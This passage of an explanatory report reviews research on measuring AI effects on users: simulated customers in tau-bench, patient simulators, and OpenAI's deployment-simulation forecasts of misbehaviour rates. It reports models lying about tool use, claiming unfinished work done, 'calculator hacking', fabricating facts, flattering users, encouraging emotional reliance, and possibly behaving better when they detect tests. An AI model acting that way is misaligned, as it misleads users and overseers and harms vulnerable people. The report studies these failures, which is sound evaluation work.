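One limitation is that participants knew what they were giving up, which could have influenced their answers. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group also dropped out before the final survey. The rates differed perhaps because the one-day group could earn a bonus of only $5.71, compared with $80 for the two-week group. The researchers had also planned the sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the loneliness result.

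Heavier users did not benefit more from stopping, but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. The first result weakens the case for reading the heavy-use findings from the MIT and OpenAI trial as causal, though the two studies involved different people and kinds of use.

Companion chatbots may affect people differently. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, partly through less contact with people. The study ran far longer than any of the trials, but it did not assign anyone to use a companion, and the 63% who did not return may have fared differently.

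A chatbot could bring short-term relief and still cause long-term harm. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people rated their loneliness before and after a 15-minute conversation with an AI companion, a general assistant or a very limited chatbot. Such a test can measure whether people feel better that day, but not whether they later see less of their friends. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but that the benefit shrank over a month.

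People can treat a product as a companion even if it isn't sold as one. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, the users' perceptions of it had moved significantly closer to their perceptions of their own companions.

### Losing practice

There is less direct evidence on whether people lose skills. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for concern partly on research into older technology, such as work linking satellite navigation to a decline in people's own navigation skills. Two weeks after the experiment by Zhao and colleagues ended, the people who had given up AI felt 0.18 standard deviations more competent. But they had not felt significantly more competent when it ended, and the researchers measured feelings of competence, not performance.

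Harm could increase without any change in the model if users lose skill at catching its mistakes. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake in 5% of documents, and its user initially catches 80% of these mistakes. One document in 100 then goes out with a serious mistake. If a year of relying on the assistant reduces the share caught to 50%, the figure rises to 2.5 in 100. The model's error rate would still be 5% in every automated test. To detect the change, researchers would need to plant errors and compare how many the same people caught at the start and end of the year.

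### Choosing between trials, donated chats and simulations

Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of studying long-term use. Randomised trials can isolate the effect of one feature, such as flattery, but people drop out, may behave differently when they know they are being watched, and usually take part for only a few weeks.

Field studies follow ordinary use through diaries, company records or donated conversations. They can cover months and a much wider range of people and tasks. Repeated surveys of the same people, like the one of Character.AI users, can also record how their lives changed. Neither method can easily show what caused a change, because so much else happens in a year. Companies also hold most of the records, and donated conversations may reveal more than the donor realised.

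Among other things, these records show when each message was sent. Someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be exploring the subject, while ten mentions over ten weeks could indicate a worsening condition. The text might be nearly identical in both cases, so an evaluator also needs the dates.

Developers can use simulations to explore dangerous conversations without putting anyone at risk, and to cover situations that are not yet common. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulated users become less realistic over long periods, and that simulations can't reveal risks absent from the models' training data. The experiment in giving up ChatGPT illustrates the difficulty. A simulated user who asks for a recipe has no mother to phone instead, unless the developer already suspects that the phone call matters and includes her in the simulation.

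## Can an AI model stand in for a human user in a test?

When a language model plays the user in a test, the quality of the test depends on how closely this simulated user behaves like a person. Two studies published in 2026 compared simulated users with people by giving both the same customer-service tasks and the same AI agent to help them.

### How a simulated user works

Both studies used τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of an online shop or an airline. Each task consists of instructions for the customer, a database of orders or bookings, and company policies that the agent must follow.

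In one shop task, the instructions describe the customer as Yusuf Rossi, who lives at a certain postcode and is "detail-oriented". His goal is to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, he wants to exchange only the thermostat.

The user model reads these instructions and writes an opening message. The agent sees only that message, so it has to ask for any other details. It looks up the order and replies, and the user model then writes its next message from the instructions and the conversation so far. The exchange ends when the user model writes an agreed stop marker or the conversation reaches a turn limit. Software then checks whether the database is in the state a correct outcome would produce.

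The rule for when a simulated user stops can affect the result as much as its persona does. If the model carries on until the agent has met its requests, the test can't measure how many customers would have given up.

Some tests also have the simulated user rate the agent afterwards, as a customer might. A model could write convincing messages but still misjudge how the conversation felt, so evaluators need to check the two skills separately.

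### 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger comparison. The researchers recruited 451 adults in the US to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people completed every task, producing 495 human conversations, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

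To summarise the results, they built an index from 0 to 100 with six equally weighted parts:

Index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 compare how users behave. ECE, the calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, written as a fraction. Eval is 100 minus the average gap between the model's and people's ratings of the agent, with the gap expressed as a percentage of the scale. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models.

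| Part of the index | People compared with each other | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| D1: communication style, such as length and politeness | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| D2: how much information users give, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| D3: doubt, certainty, questions and pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| D4: frustration, accusations and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success, (1 − ECE) × 100 | 91.9 | 88.1 |
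| Eval: ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Each behavioural score averages several measures, and each measure compares the model's figure (M) with the human figure (H) using the formula 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100. For example, 49.0% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's messages, so it scores 48 on that measure. Because the formula compares averages, a simulator could score 100 for politeness even if all its customers were equally polite.

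The equal weights also mean that a simulator with a low index can still estimate the agent's success rate well. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 61.9 overall, but its calibration error was 8.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. A developer who only wants a success rate might prefer it to DeepSeek-V3.1, whose error was 11.9 points. But a simulator can get the right rate for the wrong reasons, and might then give the wrong rate for a different agent.

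The human conversations may also be tidier than real ones. The researchers kept only those that passed a quality screen by GPT-5, which used criteria such as following the instructions and not inventing facts. One of the researchers checked 51 conversations by hand and judged 40 acceptable, but GPT-5 had rejected six of those 40. Real customers who wander off the subject or misremember an order would be a harder test for the agent, and perhaps for the simulators too.

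### Customers who are too easy to serve

People often wrote in fragments. Three words or fewer made up 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode, plus the order number if the customer had it. The human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and explained that it did not remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

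The models also objected less. When the agent found the wrong flight booking, one person repeated that it was the wrong one and bluntly refused to confirm the changes. GPT-4o replied with an apology, a request for help finding the right booking and an instruction to add three bags to a different booking. Across the study, GPT-4o changed its approach or request in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people, and expressed uncertainty in 14.6%, compared with 7.3% for people.

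These counts are approximate because they come from word lists and text patterns. For example, a customer who types "instead" while choosing a seat may count as changing approach. Zhou and colleagues also did not check whether each outburst or change of approach followed a mistake by the agent.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human users, according to the benchmark's check. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. A developer who used that simulator would have recorded a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, an underestimate of about two-fifths. The researchers call this an "easy mode", although the experiment does not isolate which simulator habits made the tasks easier.

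Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or write like people produced lower success rates than human users did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to these models' difficulty in following complex instructions, so the lower rates don't necessarily indicate a more demanding test. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

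Stronger models are not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored lower than the small Claude 3 Haiku. More capable models were better simulators only within OpenAI's GPT series. Companies train chatbots to be clear, polite and thorough, which may be the opposite of what playing an impatient customer requires.

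### When the simulated user judges the result

GPT-5.1 rated the agent as seeming more human than people did in the same conversations, by an average of 1.11 points on a three-point scale. It also gave more favorable answers about whether it would use the agent again, but slightly lower scores for whether the agent had completed the task.

The chat interface may explain part of the gap in human-likeness. It showed participants some of the agent's intermediate reasoning and database searches, and some participants said this made its replies seem long-winded. A customer on a shop's website would probably see only the replies and might find the agent less robotic.

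The automatic database check's results also differed from customers' judgments. Customers considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. They thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the conversations that the check marked as successes.

Either verdict can be wrong. The software can reject a sensible alternative solution because the database differs from the expected version, and a customer can leave satisfied without noticing that the agent ordered the wrong size. The second case is more worrying for safety, and a test would need both verdicts to detect it.

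### Calibration error with two levels of difficulty

An average success rate can hide large errors, which is why both studies also compare the rates at each level of task difficulty. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, use this formula:

Calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The vertical bars give the size of each gap, regardless of its direction.

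Suppose that 60% of conversations involve easy tasks, and that the agent succeeds in 90% of these with simulated users but 70% with people. The other 40% involve hard tasks, and the agent succeeds in 10% of these with simulated users but 40% with people. The calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 percentage points. Yet the overall success rate is 58% in both cases, because the simulation overestimates success on easy tasks and underestimates it on hard ones. A developer who compared only the averages would miss the error.

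Seshadri and colleagues ran each candidate shopping task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They selected 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. Participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in four tasks each, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with the US participants, only about five points below the simulated average. The calibration error was 15.1 points, which is not comparable with the 11.9 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 because the two studies used different agents, tasks and ways of sorting tasks by difficulty.

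The choice of user model also changed the score. The same agent succeeded on 67.0% of the benchmark's 115 shopping tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that only updated its simulated user could therefore appear to have improved its agent by nearly nine points.

### Why the errors run both ways

Testing with simulated users made tasks of medium difficulty look easier than they were with people, and the hardest tasks look harder. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with US participants. On the hardest tasks, it failed in every simulated run but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people.

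Cooperative customers could explain the first error, but not the second. Both could occur because simulated users are too much alike. For example, an agent might fail whenever a customer mentions two requests at once. If the simulated customer always does this, the agent fails every time, whereas some people will mention the requests one at a time and get what they want. The reverse can happen on an easier task, where the simulated customer always does what works and some people don't. In the Oxford medical trial, too, simulated patients gave far more uniform results than real ones.

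Sorting tasks by their success rate with simulated users probably exaggerates the error at the extremes. If an agent's true success rate with simulated users on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs (0.8^5), which would put the task in the 0% group. Success rates can't fall below zero, so any success with human users in that group counts as an underestimate by the simulation. The 100% group has the opposite problem. Each group also has only 15 simulated conversations. Repeating the simulated runs on the same tasks would show how much of the error came from the simulation and how much from the sorting.

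The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched by difficulty. They attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone and 40.0% to the user. For the failures with people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. An engineer who studied only the simulated failures would spend time on the agent's mistakes with its tools, and might overlook the need to help customers who misunderstand or leave something out.

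Some of these "user errors" may come from the test itself. The participants were following someone else's shopping instructions, and a person who forgets to ask for the cheapest lamp fails the task. A real customer would presumably remember what they wanted. The study shows that people and models play an assigned customer differently, but it is weaker evidence of how models differ from customers with needs of their own.

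### Which people does the simulation represent?

Calibration error also varied between groups of people. It was 11.7 points for US participants who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second. That difference in success rates remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

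The overall success rate for speakers of Standard American English was almost exactly the 50% that the simulation predicted, although the errors at individual levels averaged 11.7 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the simulation's overall prediction was too optimistic. A developer who relied on the simulation would have missed that the service worked worse for this group of customers.

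The gap widened with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, but the smaller group had only 22 people. The study also can't separate dialect from race, because everyone in one group was White and everyone in the other was Black. The agent may have responded to how people wrote, or the groups may have differed in some way the researchers did not measure.

Among participants aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 18.9 points in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya, compared with 13.0 for US speakers of Standard American English. When the researchers gave the simulated customers Indian names and a home in Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points.

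### Predicting security and privacy choices

Developers might also use simulated people to predict whether users will share private information or respond to a warning. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, tested such simulations against published research. They turned 15 studies of people into 30 tests, in which simulated participants completed the original questionnaires or made the same choices in written scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 100, the twelve models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64.

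When personas gave only age, sex, education and income, the models scored highest on reproducing attitudes, averaging 65.9, and lowest on behaviour, averaging 56.1. But the behaviour scores are hard to interpret because they measure how large an effect is, not how closely it matches real behaviour. The formula divides the rate of a behaviour under one condition by its rate under another, and a higher ratio earns a higher score, up to a ratio of 100. In the researchers' example, 70% of simulated participants disclose information on a casual website and 50% on a professional-looking one. That result scores only about 54, even if real people behave in exactly the same way.

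Some simulations scored above 95 for behaviour, which requires a ratio of more than 60 to 1. These simulations get the direction of the effect right but may greatly exaggerate its size. Attitude scores don't have this problem, because they measure the distance from the human results.

The results also depended on how the researchers wrote the personas. In one test, they checked whether people give more honest information when a website links to its privacy policy. With personas that described a general attitude to privacy, at least 99 of 100 simulated participants gave fake information whether or not the link was there. With personas written for that scenario, all 100 gave fake information without the link, but only 21 did with it. A developer who tried only the general personas would have concluded that the link made no difference.

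Detailed personas could also make the simulated population too uniform. When asked whether they shred or burn personal documents, 754 of 759 simulated participants with scenario-specific personas chose the highest answer. With the more general personas, 461 did, and many of the others mentioned practical obstacles, such as not owning a shredder. Like Zhou and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that larger models were often worse. GPT-4.1 averaged 50.4, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini averaged 61.0.

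These tests involve no conversation with an AI system, so they don't show how well a model can play a chatbot's user. They are more relevant to a developer who wants to predict whether people will read an approval prompt or press a button. They suggest that such predictions depend too much on the wording of the persona to replace an experiment.

### Can better instructions make simulated users realistic?

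The simplest fix is to tell the model to behave less helpfully. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the model became too uncertain and expressed less emotion than before. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

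A more elaborate method searches for good instructions automatically. Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, wrote a program that produces up to ten personas for each task. Simulated users with these personas talk to an agent, and software scores the conversations on how closely they resemble real ones and how much of the range of human behaviour they cover. A language model then rewrites the program, and the cycle repeats. The best versions included instructions such as answering only one question at a time, and produced personas such as a distracted commuter and a privacy-conscious sceptic.

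In a blind comparison, 16 people read 87 shopping conversations and judged whether each customer was human. They identified as human 80.4% of the simulated customers with the new personas, 80.0% of the real people and 46.5% of the standard simulated users. This is strong evidence that a simulated user can write like a person in this setting. It doesn't show that an agent would succeed as often with simulated users as with real people, since readers judge how a customer sounds and may not notice if a simulated customer has made the task too easy.

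In a wider range of chatbot conversations, the search produced personas that scored well on the classifier guiding it without fully matching human behaviour. The classifier gave the new personas a 99% average probability of being human, the same as for real people. But on the four behavioural measures taken from Zhou and colleagues, the personas scored 49.7, against 81.4 for people.

Chopra and colleagues also checked whether a benefit seen in simulation carried over to people. They trained one agent on conversations with standard simulated users and another on a mixture that included the new personas. The agent trained on the mixture did better against simulated customers who were sceptical, incoherent, impatient or confused. The researchers then had 36 people hold 239 live conversations with the two agents. The agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks and took unwanted actions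 in 10.2% of conversations, compared with 29.5% and 18.6% for the other agent.

Both results favour the new personas, but the evidence is tentative. If the conversations were split about evenly, a seven-point gap in success could easily be due to chance. The website also gave participants their facts a few at a time, to stop them from reciting the whole task at the start. This made participants behave more like the new personas, many of which withhold details, and may have helped the agent that had practised with those personas.

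### Simulating people who are at risk

The case for simulating users is strongest when a study could harm real participants, such as people with delusions. Psychologists can play these patients, but not after every model update.

In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for this purpose from 516 published psychotherapy cases. One model turns a patient's profile into a map of causes, which might show that fear makes it hard to concentrate or that missing work and hearing voices reinforce each other. A second model speaks as the patient and keeps some of these links hidden until the conversation brings them out. In training, the first model tries to redraw the map from the conversation, and the second learns to prefer conversations that make this possible.

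Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed SimAI and three older patient simulators for 15 minutes each. They gave SimAI the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5, and praised short, exhausted answers such as "Numb". For staying in role, they gave it 3.87, while the best older simulator got 4.47. No patients took part, so the ratings measure whether SimAI matches what clinicians expect a patient to be like.

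The researchers then used 42 simulated people to test how three models respond in long conversations. GPT-4o showed the highest risk, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then Claude Opus 4.5. The failures included bad advice, false claims about the model's own abilities, and agreement with harmful reasoning. They resembled the failures psychologists had found by playing patients themselves.

That agreement is useful support, but only on the kinds of failure and not on how often they happen. Li and colleagues caution that their safety estimates depend on how valid the simulator is and how much real behaviour it covers. Published cases also describe people who have reached a therapist, so they may be a poor guide to people who confide only in a chatbot.

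### What developers can use simulated users for

Simulated users are well suited to finding possible failures. If a model encourages a simulated patient's delusion, the developer learns that the model can respond this way. The patient needn't be typical, as long as a real person might plausibly send similar messages. A clinician can judge that from the transcript, and the developer can correct the model without waiting for someone to be harmed.

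A developer learns much less from a test that finds no serious mistakes. Even if SimAI imitated patients perfectly, a model that made no serious mistake with 42 of them could still make one with up to about 7% of such patients. Running thousands more conversations also won't show how the model responds to a kind of message the simulator never produces.

Simulated users are also useful for detecting changes in an agent. When a developer runs the same simulated customers against yesterday's version and today's, a sudden drop in success is a good reason to investigate. The user model and its instructions have to stay the same, because switching the user model from one Claude model to another moved the score by nearly nine points.

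It is less clear whether simulated users can show which of two agents would serve people better. Both customer-service studies had people talk to only one agent, so neither tested this directly. If simulated users raise both agents' scores equally, the better agent will still score higher. But an agent that is good at asking for missing details gains little when simulated customers supply them unasked, so it could score lower than an agent that people would find worse.

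The evidence does not support using simulated users alone to estimate how often something will happen to real people, or whether it happens more often to some groups. This applies to ImpactBench's scores too. Developers cannot correct these estimates by subtracting a fixed amount, because the errors differ in size and direction between tasks and groups.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. A developer would need about 360 independent conversations with people, fewer than the 495 in their study, to measure a success rate of around 64% to within five percentage points. Measuring it that precisely for each of four groups of users would take about four times as many.

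## Can tests built from real conversations predict behaviour after release?

A developer with millions of past conversations can replay messages from real users instead of having a language model imitate them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether this method, called deployment simulation, can forecast how often a model will misbehave after public release. They published their forecasts next to the rates they measured after release, so readers can see where the method worked and where it failed.

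### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting built to resemble the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
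4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for an automated grader. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT about a quarrel with her sister, and her third message asks whether she should cut off contact. The researchers delete ChatGPT's reply to that message and everything after it. The new model then answers the third message, and the grader checks only that answer.

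Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done.

The study used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts, chats with attached files and Temporary Chats. If someone discusses a private problem in a Temporary Chat, that conversation is therefore missing from both the forecast and the later check.

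Replaying ordinary conversations can measure how often a behaviour occurs in normal use, which a set of prompts written or selected to be difficult cannot. Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests, which matters because a model might behave better when it detects one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use, classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

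### Forecasts and results

OpenAI's existing method uses difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models replied badly. In the nine categories that both this method and the simulation covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the difficult prompts predicted seven (54%).

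The simulation did predict more changes correctly than the difficult prompts, but the comparison rests on few cases. Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts missed concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the scores could not predict an increase or a decrease. Of the ten changes that did not concern extremism, the simulation predicted nine correctly and the difficult prompts seven. Only four of the 13 changes came with GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers made their forecasts before seeing the results.

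Predicting the size of each rate is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Many rates barely moved between releases, so forecasts of even these rare events could seem precise without predicting any change. For GPT-5.4, repeating GPT-5.2's rates would also have given a median error of about a factor of 1.5, by calculation from the published figures.

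Williams and colleagues had made this no-change forecast the rival in their main preregistered test. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result:

Loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies graded after release, and K is the number of those flagged. A lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so it failed the test (p-value = 0.66). Common behaviours count for more in this average, and the simulation badly underestimated how often replies presented invented facts as true, which was one of the most common behaviours.

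The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
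| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe replies on self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it more than tripled, to about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

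The last three rows matter most for human-interaction risk, and in all three the no-change forecast was closer than the simulation's. The simulation predicted a slight fall in the rate of replies that encourage emotional reliance, but the rate rose by about two and a half times.

The simulation beat a forecast of no change more often when rates changed a lot. Its forecast was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Developers learn which rates have changed only after release, so they cannot choose the better forecast for each category beforehand.

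### Were these really forecasts?

The researchers submitted a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first inspected the results. They therefore made the final forecasts without having seen the results, but a developer deciding in March whether to release GPT-5.4 would not have had those forecasts.

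The March forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative. The April forecasts clearly beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.006), but Williams and colleagues then found a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. Correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047, which they advise against treating as confirmation. They also corrected a wrongly copied rate that had favoured the simulation. They report all three stages, so readers can see how much the result depended on choices made along the way.

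The evidence that the audit can find new problems is even more limited, because it comes from a single, fairly common behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later showed that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new problems, but this rules out unknown problems only if the audit reliably detects any problem that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

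### Why the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. With the same model and the same conversations, any large gap between the replayed and actual rates must come from the replay environment. The two errors multiply:

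Forecast / actual = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / actual)

The first ratio measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures the effect of the replay environment. Suppose the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, a replay of the new conversations gives 20, and a replay of the old ones gives 12. The first ratio is 12/20, or 0.6, and the second is 20/10, or 2. The forecast of 12 is only 20% too high, because the two large errors partly cancel, so a forecast can be close to the actual rate by luck.

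For GPT-5.4, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's. They say they have since fixed this. If they are right about the cause, later forecasts should be much better.

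Changes in what people write may be harder to deal with. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, so people probably used them in similar ways. A new voice mode or a model that remembers old chats could change what people write far more, and no past conversation would contain the new behaviour. Even under one model, the rates for a typical category varied more from week to week than between one release and the next, though OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's system instructions during those weeks. The researchers now think using only the most recent conversations would have reduced the error.

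Coding agents are the hardest to replay because each step depends on files and websites that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Instead, the researchers had a second language model supply the result of each command, with access to the original session and a copy of the code as it was at the time. When another model compared pairs of real and replayed sessions, it mistook the replayed one for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

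OpenAI has since used this kind of test before a release. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, the company found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI's staff are unlikely to be typical users, and a replay can't show whether the user would have stopped the agent in time.

### After the reply

The simulation ends with the new model's answer, which the woman who asked about her sister never sees. She might have argued with it, ignored it or acted on it. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several further turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates of how often the model gives a bad reply. This finding doesn't show how a reply affects the person who reads it.

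The rate of bad replies also doesn't show who receives them. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies. If these replies were spread randomly among users, someone who received 1,000 replies would have about a 27% chance of getting at least one. If they were concentrated among people who confide in ChatGPT every night, most users would never get one and a few might get dozens. The overall rate would be the same, but the second pattern would probably be more dangerous.

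A developer could check this by grouping replies by account. Williams and colleagues removed the identifiers that link conversations to accounts, which protects users' privacy but prevents that check.

The grader flags replies that encourage harmful dependence, such as one that tells a user she needs nobody else. A sensible answer contains nothing for it to flag, even if the question is that user's fortieth of the day.

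Tests built from real conversations can also miss very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as an addition to tests that can target rare failures directly by deliberately provoking bad behaviour.

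### A version with public conversations

People outside OpenAI can run a weaker version of the test. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations anonymously, and compiled a million of these conversations into a dataset called WildChat. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them to three of the GPT-5 models. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

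Tests built from conversations two or three years old predicted behaviour better than might be expected. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that WildChat even reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to the real rate. Individual forecasts could still be far off. About 95% fell within a factor of 11 of the actual rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean an actual rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

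The errors were largest, by a factor of about 37, for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat has few such conversations. It also contains little evidence about long relationships with a chatbot, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. People who had agreed to share their chats may also have left out their most sensitive problems.

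Graders outside the company can't normally read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In the main study, the average error for the dishonesty categories and similar ones rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 when graders couldn't see this reasoning, but the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the chain of thought mattered most for detecting whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

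Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Ordinary chats may therefore show how a model behaves in more dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may instead mostly reflect ordinary faults rather than dangerous behaviour.

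They also acknowledge that the judge, an OpenAI model, might favour other OpenAI models. Repeating the comparison with a different judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. Nobody has checked the ranking against the other companies' records, which only those companies hold.

### The update that users liked

Unlike automated evaluations, A/B tests compare two versions of a model while people are using them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, partly because of a favourable A/B test, and withdrew it within days.

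OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

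Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked flattery. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers, staff who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

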